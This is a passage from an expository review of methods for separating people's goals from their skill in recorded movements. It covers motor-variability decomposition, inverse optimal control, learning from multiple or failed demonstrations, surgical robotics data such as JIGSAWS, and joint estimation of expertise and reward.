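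Tolerance measures whether the player has found a good part of the map. The band is wider in some places than in others, and where it is wide, a small error in angle or speed still gives a hit. To measure how much error comes from a poor location, researchers shift the player's cloud of throws around the map without changing its shape and see how far the average error can fall. Tolerance mostly describes the player's plan, so a beginner with low tolerance may move quite consistently but have picked the wrong kind of throw.

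Noise measures the effect of random scatter around the player's usual throw. To estimate it, researchers shrink the cloud of throws towards its centre and see how much the error falls. Noise mostly reflects execution, and it is the closest of the three to what a measure like s captures.

Covariation measures whether errors in angle and speed compensate for each other. Suppose that the miss equals the angle error plus the speed error, in suitable units. A player makes one throw with errors of +1 and +1 and another with −1 and −1, so the ball misses by 2 each time. If each angle error had been paired with the other throw's speed error, the errors would have cancelled and both throws would have hit the target. Researchers re-pair the recorded angles and speeds in this way to see how much better the results could have been. Strong covariation is hard to assign to either plan or execution, because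 it may mean that the player corrects one error with another during the throw, or that they have learned a movement in which the two naturally offset each other.

Müller and Sternad had 29 children aged 12 and 13 make 640 throws each over two days. Tolerance improved first and noise fell later, while covariation contributed little. Girls started further from the target and improved by 10.8 cm on average, compared with 6.2 cm for boys. This difference in improvement was mostly in tolerance and was no longer significant after adjusting for starting level. Children who started worse appear to have improved mainly by finding a better throw.

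Adults who practised for longer showed a different pattern. Abe and Sternad (2013), in *Directionality in distribution and temporal structure of variability in skill acquisition*, followed 13 people who made 1,080 throws over six days. Their average error fell from 9.19 cm in the first 60 throws to 2.98 cm in the last 60. Tolerance improved and levelled off by the end of the first day, covariation improved over about two days, and noise stayed roughly constant.

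This is a serious problem for a model that represents practice only as a fall in random error, because most of the adults became much more accurate with little reduction in noise. They did so by changing where they threw from on the map and how their errors combined. If beginners in surgery learn in the same way, many of their early mistakes come from a poor plan, and anyone applying the softmax rule can easily mistake that plan for a different goal.

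There is some doubt about the goal even in skittles. Abe and Sternad encouraged participants to get as many hits as possible, defining a hit as a pass within 1.2 cm of the target's centre, but they measured improvement by average distance from the target. A player trying only for hits might accept a few very bad misses that raise the average. The best throw also depends on the player. *Neuromotor Noise, Error Tolerance and Velocity-Dependent Costs in Skilled Performance* defines tolerance over the range of the person's own variability, so an unsteady player may do best in a wide, forgiving region that a steady player has no reason to prefer.

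### Does the division depend on the coordinates?

The three-part division has a technical weakness that matters for surgical kinematics. Smeets and Louw, in *The Contribution of Covariation to Skill Improvement Is an Ambiguous Measure*, simulated a person learning to throw at a target 2 m away. They made the person improve only by moving to a more tolerant region, with constant noise and no covariation. They then analyzed the same throws twice, first with horizontal and vertical speed and then with angle and total speed. The table shows how each component changed the average error between the first and second blocks of 100 throws:

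| Component | Horizontal and vertical speed | Angle and total speed |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance | −0.326 m | −0.598 m |
| Noise | +0.008 m | −0.049 m |
| Covariation | −0.004 m | +0.326 m |

The first analysis correctly attributed the improvement to tolerance. The second made it look as if covariation had got much worse and an even larger gain in tolerance had made up for it. Smeets and Louw conclude that researchers can't separate the components without knowing which variables the person controls.

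Sternad, Park and colleagues (2010), in *Coordinate Dependence of Variability Analysis*, partly agree. They simulated 500 reaches to a line and analyzed them with a later version of the method, using two common definitions of the elbow angle. The tolerance cost (0.48 mm) and noise cost (5.91 mm) were identical under both definitions, but the covariation cost was 0.08 mm under one and 4.25 mm under the other. In real skittles data from one expert, a more complicated change of coordinates also affected the tolerance cost on the first day, when the throws were widely scattered. The differences largely disappeared with practice.

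So tolerance and noise are fairly dependable for someone whose movements are already consistent, but less so for a beginner. Covariation is doubtful for both. Nobody knows which of the JIGSAWS kinematic variables, if any, match those a surgeon's brain controls.

In *A Hessian-based decomposition*, Tommasino, Maselli and colleagues (2021) extend this kind of analysis to unconstrained throwing, where many more joints are free to move. Like the skittles method, their method needs a function that links each action to its outcome.

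### Inverse optimal control

Inverse optimal control uses the whole path of a movement, while the experiments so far mainly use its end or the moment of release. It is a form of inverse reinforcement learning for continuous movement, and it usually describes the goal with a cost function, which is a reward function with the sign reversed. A typical cost function is a weighted sum of the squared distance from the target and the squared size of the commands sent to the muscles. The researcher looks for the weights that best explain the movement.

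Noise affects these weights in a way that is easy to miss. Suppose that a person's hand is a distance e from the target and they make a correction u. They dislike the remaining error, (e − u)², and the effort, r u², where r is how much they dislike effort. Human movements also get noisier as they get larger, so suppose that the standard deviation of the correction is c times its size. The expected cost is then

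(e − u)² + c²u² + r u²

and the best correction is u = e/(1 + r + c²).

A person who corrects 80% of each error could have an effort weight of r = 0.25 and no noise, or r = 0 and a noise level of c = 0.5. In the first case, the person undercorrects to save effort, and in the second, because large corrections are unreliable. A method that ignores noise would infer the same cost function in both cases.

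Repeated movements can distinguish the two people if the researcher trusts the model. When the error is 10 mm, the first person always corrects it by 8 mm, while the second corrects it by 8 mm on average, with a standard deviation of 4 mm. This scatter makes the second person look less skilled, but it also helps the researcher infer their goal.

*Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics* (Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf, 2021) presents a method for whole movements that includes this kind of noise. In its model, a person has only a noisy sense of where the hand is, combines this with a prediction to estimate the hand's position, and chooses each command to minimize the expected future cost. The researcher sees the hand but not the person's estimate, so the method calculates how likely the recorded path is under each candidate cost function, allowing for the different estimates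 the person might have had along the way. Schultheis and colleagues tested the method on simulated movements, where they knew the true costs, and also applied it to experimental data.

The method recovers how strongly a person weighs one part of the cost against another, such as accuracy against effort. The researcher has to supply the list of parts, along with a model of how commands move the hand. The method also assumes that the person plans optimally given the noise and understands their own body correctly. These assumptions supply information that behavior alone can't provide.

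*Inverse Stochastic Optimal Control for Linear-Quadratic Gaussian and Linear-Quadratic Sensorimotor Control Models* (2022) estimates both the noise levels and the cost weights from recorded movements, so noise doesn't have to be measured separately. The method still requires a linear model of movement and a quadratic cost. Körding and Wolpert's results suggest that a quadratic cost is only approximately right, and less so for large errors, which beginners make most often.

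*Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (2024) allows other costs. Its method trains a neural network in advance to approximate what an optimal person would do under many combinations of noise, beliefs and costs. Researchers can then infer those quantities from a person's actions without solving the decision problem again for each combination. The method can also show when the data don't distinguish a belief from a cost. For example, a person who consistently reaches short of the target may expect targets to be nearby or may want to save effort.

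A cost function that fits one set of movements may not be the reason for them. Berniker, O'Brien and colleagues (2013), in *An Examination of the Generalizability of Motor Costs*, argue that a cost function said to cause a movement should also predict new movements. They therefore tested whether costs inferred in one setting could explain the same people's behavior in settings with different dynamics. This is a good test for surgical data too, since an inferred goal that fits only the exercise it came from may do little more than describe the person's habits.

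### Applying this to surgery

A suturing exercise has several goals at once: accurate entry and exit, gentle handling of the tissue, a secure stitch and a reasonable time. Nobody tells the surgeon how much to slow down for a given gain in accuracy. Inverse optimal control could estimate how much weight the surgeon gives each goal, but it would need a model of how the needle, thread and tissue move, and the JIGSAWS kinematics don't record that motion.

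People may not divide their effort well between parts of a task even when they know the payoffs. Wu, Dal Martello and Maloney (2009), in *Sub-Optimal Allocation of Time in Sequential Movements*, paid people to touch two targets in order within a time limit. Participants could spend more time on whichever target was worth more, but they didn't divide the time optimally. A method that assumed they did would infer the wrong values for the targets. Suturing trials have many more steps, and no known payoffs to compare with the inferred values.

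The best aim probably depends on skill in suturing, as it does in darts. A stitch too close to the edge of a wound can tear out, so an unsteady trainee has good reason to aim further from the edge than an expert would. A trainee's stitches could be consistently too far out because of a sensible allowance for a shaky hand, a mistaken idea of the right distance, or a preference for wide stitches. A separate exercise in which the trainee touches marked dots, like the 50 darts at the bullseye, would give an estimate of their steadiness and help test the first explanation.

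ROSMA comes closest to the laboratory design, because participants knew they would lose one point for each second and 15 for each dropped sleeve. Suppose that carrying a sleeve carefully takes four extra seconds. The extra care is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a drop by more than 4/15, or about 27 percentage points. A novice who can cut the chance from 40% to 10% should slow down, while an expert who can cut it from 5% to 1% should not. Both would be making the right choice for the same goal, but a program that compared only their speeds might infer that the novice cared more about avoiding drops.

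## Can the intended motion be recovered by combining imperfect trials?

If a person attempts the same movement several times and goes wrong in a different way each time, what the attempts have in common may be close to what the person meant to do. Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008), in *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, turned this idea into an algorithm for flying a model helicopter, and roboticists later used a similar approach for surgical knots. The algorithm estimates the path the demonstrator was trying to follow, rather than a reward function.

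### One hidden path behind several flights

An expert pilot flew a remote-controlled helicopter through stunts such as loops, flips and rolls, several times each. Writing down the right path for a stunt by hand is hard because the helicopter must be physically able to fly it. The pilot's flights were all physically possible, but none was perfect.

Averaging the flights moment by moment doesn't work. The average of several flyable paths may not be flyable, and the pilot reaches each part of the stunt at a slightly different time. The timing problem also arises in surgery. Suppose a trainee twice lifts a needle 4 mm and lowers it again, but starts one step later the second time:

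| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lift (mm) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Second lift (mm) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Average (mm) | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The average never rises above 3 mm, although both lifts reached 4 mm.

Coates and colleagues instead assume that there is one hidden trajectory, the intended path, and that each flight is a noisy copy of it with stretched or compressed timing. The basic model has two equations:

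z(t+1) = f(z(t)) + noise

yₖ(j) = z(τₖ(j)) + noise

z(t) is the helicopter's intended state and control inputs at step t. The function f is a rough physics model that predicts the next state from the current one. It keeps the intended path close to something the helicopter can fly. The jth reading from flight k is yₖ(j), and τₖ(j) is the matching step of the intended path. The noise in the readings includes sensor errors and the pilot's mistakes.

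τ moves forward by one, two or three steps from each reading to the next. The intended path has twice as many steps as the average flight has readings, so two steps is normal speed, one is half speed, and three is one and a half times normal speed.

### Finding the path

The timing would be easy to work out if the path were known, and the path would be easy to estimate if the timing were known. The algorithm therefore starts with a guess and repeats three steps:

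1. **Alignment.** It matches each flight to the current estimate of the path by dynamic time warping, a technique from speech recognition. For each reading and each step of the path, it adds the mismatch at that point to the cheapest of the three permitted ways of getting there. Tracing back from the end gives the best timing for the whole flight.
2. **Smoothing.** It then estimates the path with a Kalman smoother, which weighs the aligned flights against the physics model's prediction.
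3. **Noise.** It re-estimates how far the flights and the physics model can be trusted, and how often the timing moves by one, two or three steps.

Suppose the physics model predicts a height of 10 m and five aligned flights average 13 m. If the prediction and each flight have the same standard deviation, the smoother weights all six equally and estimates (10 + 5 × 13)/6 = 12.5 m. It does this along the whole path and also uses later readings to correct earlier estimates.

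Coates and colleagues extended the basic model in three ways. They gave each flight its own slowly changing drift, because even an expert's helicopter wanders during a stunt. They corrected the physics model wherever all the flights departed from it in the same way, for example because of airflow. They also included advice from the expert, which the algorithm treats as an extra measurement with its own margin of error. For flips, the advice was that the helicopter should stay in one place.

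They call this advice "a direct observation of the pilot's intended trajectory", so some of the information about the goal came from asking the pilot.

### Comparison with the pilot

The inferred loops were rounder and more consistent than the pilot's, although nobody had programmed the algorithm to make loops round. This is good evidence that combining the flights recovered part of what the pilot intended.

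To fly the inferred path, the helicopter's controller used a reward function that penalized departures from the path, and it replanned the next two seconds of flight twenty times a second. In the tic-toc, the helicopter swings back and forth with its tail pointing at the ground. A hand-designed path had failed repeatedly, but the helicopter flew the learned path on its first attempt. Coates and colleagues report that it clearly outperformed the pilot's demonstrations.

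According to the paper's abstract, the helicopter beat the pilot's demonstrations in all cases, but according to its introduction, the helicopter flew as well as the pilot and often better. *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (Abbeel, Coates and Ng, 2010) repeats the weaker claim, which is safer to cite. The 2008 paper compares the helicopter with the pilot using plots of their paths, and its main numbers measure other things. In rolls, the helicopter's position had a standard deviation of about 2.3 m, compared with 4.6 m for an earlier automatic controller. In a full airshow, the position error fell from 3.29 m to 1.75 m after the team added data from the helicopter's own flights to its physics model. This drop shows that the helicopter followed its target path more closely, but not that the path was what the pilot intended.

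Abbeel and colleagues also left out the pilot's worst flights. They usually collected about ten demonstrations and used only the five or so that were reasonably good, so someone who knew what the stunt should look like had judged the flights before the algorithm combined them.

### Surgical knots

Van den Berg and colleagues applied the approach to surgery in *Superhuman performance of surgical tasks by robots using iterative learning* (2010). People moved a surgical robot's arms by hand through two tasks, a figure eight and a two-handed knot. The researchers extracted a smooth reference path from recordings of these movements and had the robot follow it at gradually increasing speeds.

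To keep the robot on the path, they used a form of iterative learning control. After each run, the robot compares where its instrument went with where it should have been, and adjusts its commands for the next run. In the simplest version,

new command = old command + gain × error

If the instrument reaches only 9 mm when it should be at 10 mm, a gain of 0.5 moves the command for that moment 0.5 mm further on the next run. The robot's movements became smoother than the human-guided ones, and 7 to 10 times faster than the best of them. People had guided the robot by pushing its arms, so this doesn't mean the robot tied knots 7 to 10 times faster than a surgeon.

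The method took the path from the demonstrations and the speed from the practice runs. The researchers themselves decided that faster was better. If the demonstrators had moved slowly to protect the thread, the method would have discarded that part of their goal.

The robot also depended on finding everything in the same place. *Apprenticeship Learning for Autonomous Flight and Surgical Robotics* (Abbeel, 2011) includes among its limitations that the surgical skills were specific to their starting conditions and that the robots were "blind". Osa and colleagues later addressed the dependence on starting conditions by learning how the aligned trajectories change with the situation. According to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), their two-armed system could adapt its movements in real time in tasks that imitated knot tying and cutting soft tissue.

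Iterative learning control is still used. *Improving Needle Penetration via Precise Rotational Insertion Using Iterative Learning Control* (2025) applies it to needle insertion for eye surgery, with one loop correcting the tool's path and another compensating for the motors. In *Learning Deformable Object Manipulation Using Task-Level Iterative Learning Control* (2026), a robot learned to tie a knot with a one-handed flick, succeeding within ten trials on every type of rope tested. These methods are good at reaching a known target, but they don't help infer what the target should be.

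### Shared errors and mixed strategies

Combining trials works when the errors differ. Suppose that every trainee wants to enter the tissue at the marked dot but enters 2 mm early on average, with 1 mm of random scatter. The standard error of the average is 1/√n mm for n trials:

| Trials | Standard error of the average | Typical distance of the average from the dot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 mm | 2.24 mm |
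| 10 | 0.32 mm | 2.02 mm |
| 100 | 0.10 mm | 2.00 mm |

After ten trials, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.4 to 2.6 mm before the dot, which excludes the point everyone was aiming for. In the helicopter model, an error shared by every flight ends up mostly in the intended path or the physics correction, because the model assumes that the pilot's own errors average out.

Advice can help, but repeated trials can gradually outweigh it. Suppose the learner is told that the needle should enter at the dot, give or take 0.3 mm, and treats this as one more measurement in the basic model. Its estimate is still 0.9 mm early after ten trials, and the error grows to 1.8 mm after 100 because the model counts each trial as new evidence.

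Recording more people is better than recording more trials by one person, if their habits differ. Suppose each person has a consistent bias, and these biases vary around zero with a standard deviation of 2 mm. Ten trials by one person then typically leave an error of about 2 mm, while one trial from each of ten people leaves about 0.7 mm. But people who learned from the same teacher may share a bias, and so may people who work from the same camera angle, as everyone in JIGSAWS did.

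Averaging can also fail when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose half the surgeons wrap the thread around the gripper clockwise and half anticlockwise. At time t, the instrument is at (cos t, sin t) in one group and at (cos t, −sin t) in the other. The average is (cos t, 0), which goes back and forth along a straight line. A robot following it would never make a loop, so it would not tie a knot, even though every surgeon did. The helicopter demonstrations largely avoided this problem because one pilot was repeating one stunt.

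### Splitting a task into subgoals

People who move differently may still pass through the same important points. Krishnan, Garg and colleagues, in *Transition State Clustering* (2017), look for these points without using labeled gestures. Their program describes each trial as a series of simple motions and marks where one changes to the next, such as when the needle stops approaching the tissue and enters it. It then groups the changes that occur under similar conditions in different trials and discards those that seem to come from inconsistent movement. The method works even when surgeons take different routes between subgoals, as long as they reach the subgoals in a partly consistent order.

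The program was tested on 67 recordings of suturing and needle passing, which matches the number of such trials in JIGSAWS. It found 73% of the transitions that human experts had marked in suturing and 83% of those in needle passing, not counting false alarms. It also relied on human annotations of when an instrument was grasping the needle and when the needle had penetrated the tissue. These are two of the most useful clues to a surgeon's subgoals, and they are missing from the kinematic data.

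Splitting the task doesn't remove a shared error. If everyone enters 2 mm early, the entry points will be centered 2 mm early. Splitting also doesn't determine which way to wrap the thread between two subgoals.

In *Task segmentation based on transition state clustering for surgical robot assistance*, Yamada, Colan and colleagues (2024) replaced the hand annotations with features that a neural network extracts from the video. From 14 demonstrations of moving a silicone tube between pegs, their program learned to recognize nine segments, with 85% accuracy on test trials. When it detects a transition, the robot turns the tool to a suitable angle for the next step. Four people without surgical training averaged 53.9 seconds with this help and 62.5 without it. The researchers set the tool angles in advance, so the program had to recognize which step the person had reached but not what they wanted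 to do there.

### Learning from failed attempts

Sometimes every demonstration fails. *Donut as I do* (Grollman and Billard, 2011) describes a robot that avoids repeating the failed actions but searches near them, on the assumption that the person's attempts were roughly right.

Their longer paper, *Robot Learning from Failed Demonstrations* (2012), explains the method. An ordinary bell curve around the demonstrated actions would make the robot most likely to copy the average failure. Grollman and Billard replace it with a "donut", made by doubling a wide bell curve and subtracting a narrow one. With standard deviations of 4 mm and 2 mm, for example, the donut is zero at the failed action and highest about 3.8 mm to either side.

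The donut is wider where the person's attempts varied more. Where they varied little, the robot stays close to them, because Grollman and Billard treat low variation as a sign of confidence. This works badly for a consistent mistake. If every attempt enters 2 mm early with little variation, the robot's first attempts will be almost the same.

The method was tested on two tasks, flipping a foam block onto its end and launching a ball into a basket with a catapult. Starting from two failed human attempts, the robot needed 4.2 tries on average to flip the block and 6.7 to hit the basket. It received no score for its failures, but it stopped when it succeeded, so someone or something still had to recognize success.

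The method did much worse when the robot had to choose four numbers at once. In one hard test with a single correct setting, for five of the six people, searching around the person's last attempt took fewer tries than avoiding all the failures. For one of those five, it took 335 tries instead of 6,547. The last attempt was probably useful because people had been correcting themselves as they went. A method that gives all of a trainee's attempts equal weight discards that information.

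*Learning from Failed Demonstrations in Unreliable Systems* (Rai, de Chambrier and Billard, 2013) reports more success with robot table tennis, where the robot learned faster from failed human demonstrations than with a random strategy.

*Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey, reports that researchers frequently discard failed and suboptimal robot trajectories, even though parts of them can be reused. Some recent methods use successes and failures differently. In *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026), a robot copies only the successful trajectories and uses the failed ones to learn which situations are bad.

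Other new methods focus on the robot's own failures. *FAR* (2026) estimates which actions caused a failed attempt and steers the robot away from them on the next try. *Learning from Failure* (2026) uses models trained on human videos to predict the outcomes of alternative actions, and trains the robot on the better actions. All of these methods need to know which attempts failed, or at least which outcomes are better, and in a suturing trial that requires already knowing a good deal about the goal.

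### Correcting a trainee's movements

A training robot could also adjust a novice's movements while leaving the aim alone. Soleymani, Li and Tavakoli, in *Deep Neural Skill Assessment and Transfer* (2021), attempted this with JIGSAWS. They first trained a neural network to tell experts from novices using 20 seconds of the right hand's position. A second program then altered a novice's trajectory step by step to reduce a total loss:

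total loss = α × intention loss + β × skill loss

The skill loss is smaller when the network's features for the altered movement resemble its features for an expert's movement. The intention loss is smaller when the altered movement stays close to the original. The weights α and β set the balance between the two losses.

The intention loss treats what the trainee did as what the trainee intended. Across 30 trajectories by novices and less expert surgeons, the corrections moved the path by at most 1 mm. If a trainee entered 2 mm early, the corrected path would still enter at least 1 mm early.

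The altered trajectories had less tremor and were smoother and more predictable, and the network rated them as more expert. But the same network had guided the changes, so its higher ratings are weak evidence of better surgery. Soleymani and colleagues didn't test whether the altered movements would produce better stitches. They found that different experts led to much the same corrections, which they regard as a strength. It may equally mean that the method mostly smooths the path, and they themselves compare the method to a high-performance filter.

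The network's reported accuracy of 98% is also hard to interpret, because the team cut each trial into many overlapping samples and doesn't report testing the network on surgeons it wasn't trained on. In another test, five right-handed people traced a squiggly line with each hand, and the network's confidence that the movement was skilled was higher for the right hand in 29 of 30 comparisons. This is better evidence that it can recognize steady movement, although the participants had practiced the task with their right hand.

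*Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) allows larger changes to what a person did. It considers actions the person might have meant to show and looks for a simple policy that explains the overall trend, without extra labels. If someone teaching a robot air hockey sometimes misses the puck, the robot can learn to hit it instead of copying the misses. This should help with erratic mistakes, but it won't correct the trainees who always enter early, because "enter 2 mm before the dot" is about as simple as "enter at the dot".

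## Can a person's goal and skill be estimated together?

The helicopter algorithm could treat the pilot's departures from a common path as noise because one expert was repeating one stunt. When people differ in skill and perhaps in their goals, an algorithm has to estimate both from the same recordings. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that this can't work without assumptions about the mistakes people make, so the methods differ mainly in those assumptions.

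### Treating skill as part of the goal

The simplest approach does not separate goal from skill. *A Function Approximation Method for Model-based High-Dimensional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Burdick, 2017) fitted a reward function to the JIGSAWS experts' demonstrations and then measured how badly that function predicted everyone else's.

Inverse reinforcement learning is usually slow because the program has to work out the best behavior again for every reward function it considers. Li and Burdick avoid this by training a neural network to produce a single number for each state s:

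f(s) = r(s) + γV(s)

Here r(s) is the reward for being in the state, V(s) is the most reward a person could still collect afterwards, and γ is a discount slightly below 1. The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the average of f over the states that the action may lead to. V(s) is the highest of these values, so the reward can be calculated by subtraction:

r(s) = f(s) − γ max Q(s, a)

Any f therefore gives a reward function and action values consistent with it. Training adjusts f until the softmax rule gives the experts' recorded actions the highest possible probability. The researchers set the amount of choice noise in advance.

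In JIGSAWS, each state was a list of 38 positions and velocities. Li and Burdick treated changes in the instruments' acceleration as the surgeon's actions and grouped them into 10,000 types. They trained the network on the experts and tested it on the novices and intermediates. In all three exercises, it predicted the intermediates better than it predicted the novices, and Li and Burdick concluded that the method can be used to evaluate operators.

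A later version, *Human motion analysis in medical robotics via high-dimensional inverse reinforcement learning* (Li and Burdick, 2020), states the underlying assumption that a person's skill is encoded in their innate reward function. Taken literally, this means that an unskilled surgeon wants something different from a skilled one. The paper also applies the method to patients with spinal cord injuries.

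The results fit other explanations equally well. Suppose that experts back out of a slanted entry 88% of the time. A program that always predicts "back out" then mispredicts 12% of their choices. A novice would back out only 62% of the time, and the program would mispredict 38% of the novice's choices, if the novice had the same goal as the experts but four times the choice noise, or if the novice were as steady as the experts but cared a quarter as much about the slant.

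The score can also penalize skilled surgeons. A steady surgeon who always wraps the thread in the opposite direction from the experts may be harder to predict than a clumsy one who wraps it as they do. Because JIGSAWS has only two experts, whose suturing got the lowest average rating, a high error mostly means that someone moves differently from those two.

Li and Burdick could have tested the noise explanation by keeping the experts' reward function and fitting a separate T to each novice. If this model predicted a novice's actions as well as a reward function fitted to that novice, there would be no reason to think the novice had a different goal.

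### A joint estimate

*Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations* (Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić, 2020) estimates a goal and a noise level for each person. It defines expertise as the ability to choose the actions that best serve one's own objective. By this definition, someone who reliably does what they want is an expert, even if a rater dislikes the result.

They describe the goal by a list of weights w, such as how much the person cares about a short route compared with staying out of restricted areas. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each combination of weights and choice noise:

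P(w, T | D) ∝ P(D | w, T) P(w) P(T)

D is the set of demonstrations. P(D | w, T) is the probability that a person with weights w and noise level T would take every recorded action. The last two terms are the learner's prior beliefs.

For example, suppose that a trainee meets ten slanted entries and backs out of seven. As before, a trainee who wants accuracy sees one point more in backing out, and a trainee who wants speed sees one point more in pushing on. If the learner considers three values of T and starts with equal belief in all six combinations, it ends up with these probabilities:

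| Goal | T = 0.25 | T = 1 | T = 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.1% | 51% | 35% | 86% |
| Speed | 0.0% | 1% | 13% | 14% |

The odds in favor of accuracy are about 6 to 1. They would have been nearly 9 million to 1 if the learner had assumed an expert with T = 0.25, because such a steady person would almost never push on three times by mistake. In the joint estimate, the three exceptions are evidence that the trainee is noisy, which makes the other seven choices less informative.

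This works only because the size of the reward is fixed, so the learner can't trade it off against the noise. In their main tests, Carreno-Medrano and colleagues fix the size by making the weights add up to 1. A person who doesn't care much about anything will therefore look unskilled. They also require every weight to be zero or more, which rules out people who want the opposite of what the task asks.

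The method needs a complete list of the things people might care about, and it assumes that people know what their actions will do. But it needs less data than some earlier work. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues mention an educational-game study that estimated students' expertise and motivation together but needed data from the whole student population.

### Tests on simulated people

Carreno-Medrano and colleagues first tested the method on simulated people steering a robot across grids with preferred-direction roads, zones to avoid, slow zones and busy zones. Each simulated person had their own noise level and weights for five features, and made 20 trips to the same destination from different starting points.

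The researchers ran 300 such tests and compared the joint estimate with two alternatives, one that estimated only the noise while assuming the wrong weights, and one that estimated only the weights while assuming the wrong noise level. They measured the results by regret, which here is the average gap between each position's value under the person's true weights and its value under the estimated weights, relative to the highest true value.

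Assuming the wrong noise level made regret about a hundred times larger. This is a good reason not to assume everyone is an expert, but the comparison was harsh because the researchers deliberately took the wrong noise level from a different skill group, while the joint method always had the right answer among its options. Removing that answer raised the joint method's regret about sixfold.

The method usually identified the right skill group within five trips, and regret was close to zero after about ten. It recovered the weights of the least skilled people less accurately, although regret was low for them too. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues suggest that different weights can produce the same behavior.

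A less encouraging explanation for the low regret is that the paper's version of the softmax rule adds a bonus for unpredictable behavior, which grows with T. At T = 5, this bonus can be worth almost 7 points per step, while the weights add up to only 1. Most of the value then comes from the bonus, so even badly wrong weights can produce low regret. A robot that used those weights to plan without noise might still do something the person didn't want.

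A second version of the method searches over all possible weights and noise levels instead of a short list. When the correct values weren't on the list, the search cut regret by a factor of about 2.5, but it took four times as long to run.

### Six people with one trip each

The test on real people used data from an earlier study in which eight users received the floor plan of a simulated warehouse. Each drew the roads a robot should follow and the areas it should not enter, then steered the robot to a target. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues used six of the eight trips because one was missing and another had gaps.

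With only one trip per person, they considered just 19 combinations of weights and five noise levels. The table shows the average estimates for each user, along with some facts about the trip:

| User | Noise T | Weight on a short route | Weight on avoiding restricted areas | Weight on using roads | Steps | Wrong-way moves | Restricted-area violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0 | 148 | 3 | 0 |
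| 02 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 130 | 15 | 0 |
| 05 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0 | 0.34 | 168 | 36 | 6 |
| 06 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 162 | 23 | 0 |
| 07 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 132 | 15 | 0 |
| 08 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 | 176 | 40 | 0 |

Users 05 and 08 took the longest routes and made the most wrong-way moves, so they were plausibly the least skilled. User 07's noise estimate is harder to explain. It is nearly three times as high as user 02's, although user 07's trip was almost the same length, with the same number of wrong-way moves and no restricted-area violations.

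The average hides two different explanations. According to Carreno-Medrano and colleagues, user 07 could be a skilled driver who didn't care about roads, or an unskilled one who didn't care about restricted areas. The figures in the table are what one would get from these two possibilities:

| Explanation of user 07 | Probability | T | Short route | Restricted areas | Roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
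| Skilled, indifferent to roads | 19% | 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Unskilled, indifferent to restricted areas | 81% | 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Average | | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.27 |

A robot that averaged the two explanations would act as if the person were moderately unskilled and cared slightly about restricted areas, which matches neither explanation. It would be safer for the robot to consider both explanations possible and stay out of restricted areas until the user clarified which was right. One more trip might be enough, if the shortest route crossed a restricted area.

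User 05's result is more troubling. This user drew areas that the robot must not enter, then drove the robot into them six times, and the method gave avoiding them a weight of exactly zero. The 36 wrong-way moves and 47 changes of direction suggest that the user was struggling with the controls. The method inferred that user 05 was unskilled, but it still treated the violations as consistent with indifference to those areas.

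The violations can't fully explain the zero, because user 08 also received a zero without entering any restricted area. Perhaps these areas were rarely in the way, so staying out of them was weak evidence that a user cared about avoiding them.

The user's drawing was much better evidence, but the method used it only to mark where the areas were. The method could also have treated the drawing as evidence that the user wanted the robot to avoid those areas, by starting with a low probability that the user gave avoiding them zero weight. This would still be an assumption, because the user might have drawn rules for a working robot and then ignored them during a test drive.

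Carreno-Medrano and colleagues checked the estimates by calculating the best route under each user's inferred weights. These routes were shorter than the users' own and mostly broke fewer rules. User 05's best route didn't enter any restricted areas, even though the weight on avoiding them was zero, presumably because following the roads kept the robot out of them. If a road were blocked, the robot could cut through a restricted area without penalty under the inferred goal.

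The check also produced an odd result for user 01, who was on the preferred roads for 86 of 148 steps, but whose inferred weight on roads was zero. The ideal route didn't use those roads. User 01 was not asked whether it was better than the route they took.

Recording people in more varied settings would help. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that if actions have sufficiently different effects across the settings, a learned reward function can work in a new setting even when the data don't fully determine that function.

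Another option is to ask for a second demonstration. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, the robot directs the person's attention to features they seemed to neglect in the first demonstrations. It then assumes that in the new demonstrations the person acts more reliably on those features than on the others. If user 05 drove again after a reminder about restricted areas and still went through them, indifference to those areas would be a much better explanation.

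### Estimating each demonstrator's bias

Random noise can't explain a trainee who makes the same mistake every time. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, by Beliaev and Pedarsani, deals with this by giving each person a bias as well as a noise level. The method is called IRLEED. It assumes that there is one true reward function r, and that person i acts on a distorted version of it:

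rᵢ = r + εᵢ

The bias εᵢ may make the person overvalue some outcomes and undervalue others. The person then chooses actions by the softmax rule, with their own noise level.

IRLEED estimates the shared reward function together with each person's bias and noise level. It adjusts each person's bias to match that person's behavior, and adjusts the shared reward function to match a weighted average of everyone's behavior, giving more weight to less noisy people. If its model of a person collects more reward than the person did, IRLEED raises its estimate of that person's noise.

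IRLEED differs from Carreno-Medrano and colleagues' method in what it counts as a mistake. If one surgeon wants a neat stitch and another wants a quick one, their method would give the surgeons different goals, while IRLEED would estimate one goal in between and treat both surgeons as biased.

The shared reward function isn't unique, because the program can always move part of it into the biases. Suppose that three trainees' choices show how much they prefer the marked dot to a spot on its left. Their preferences are worth 3, 1 and −1 points, so the third trainee prefers the spot on the left. All of these explanations fit equally well:

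| True reward for the dot | The trainees' biases | Sum of squared biases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 1, −1 | 11 |
| 1 | 2, 0, −2 | 8 |
| 3 | 0, −2, −4 | 20 |

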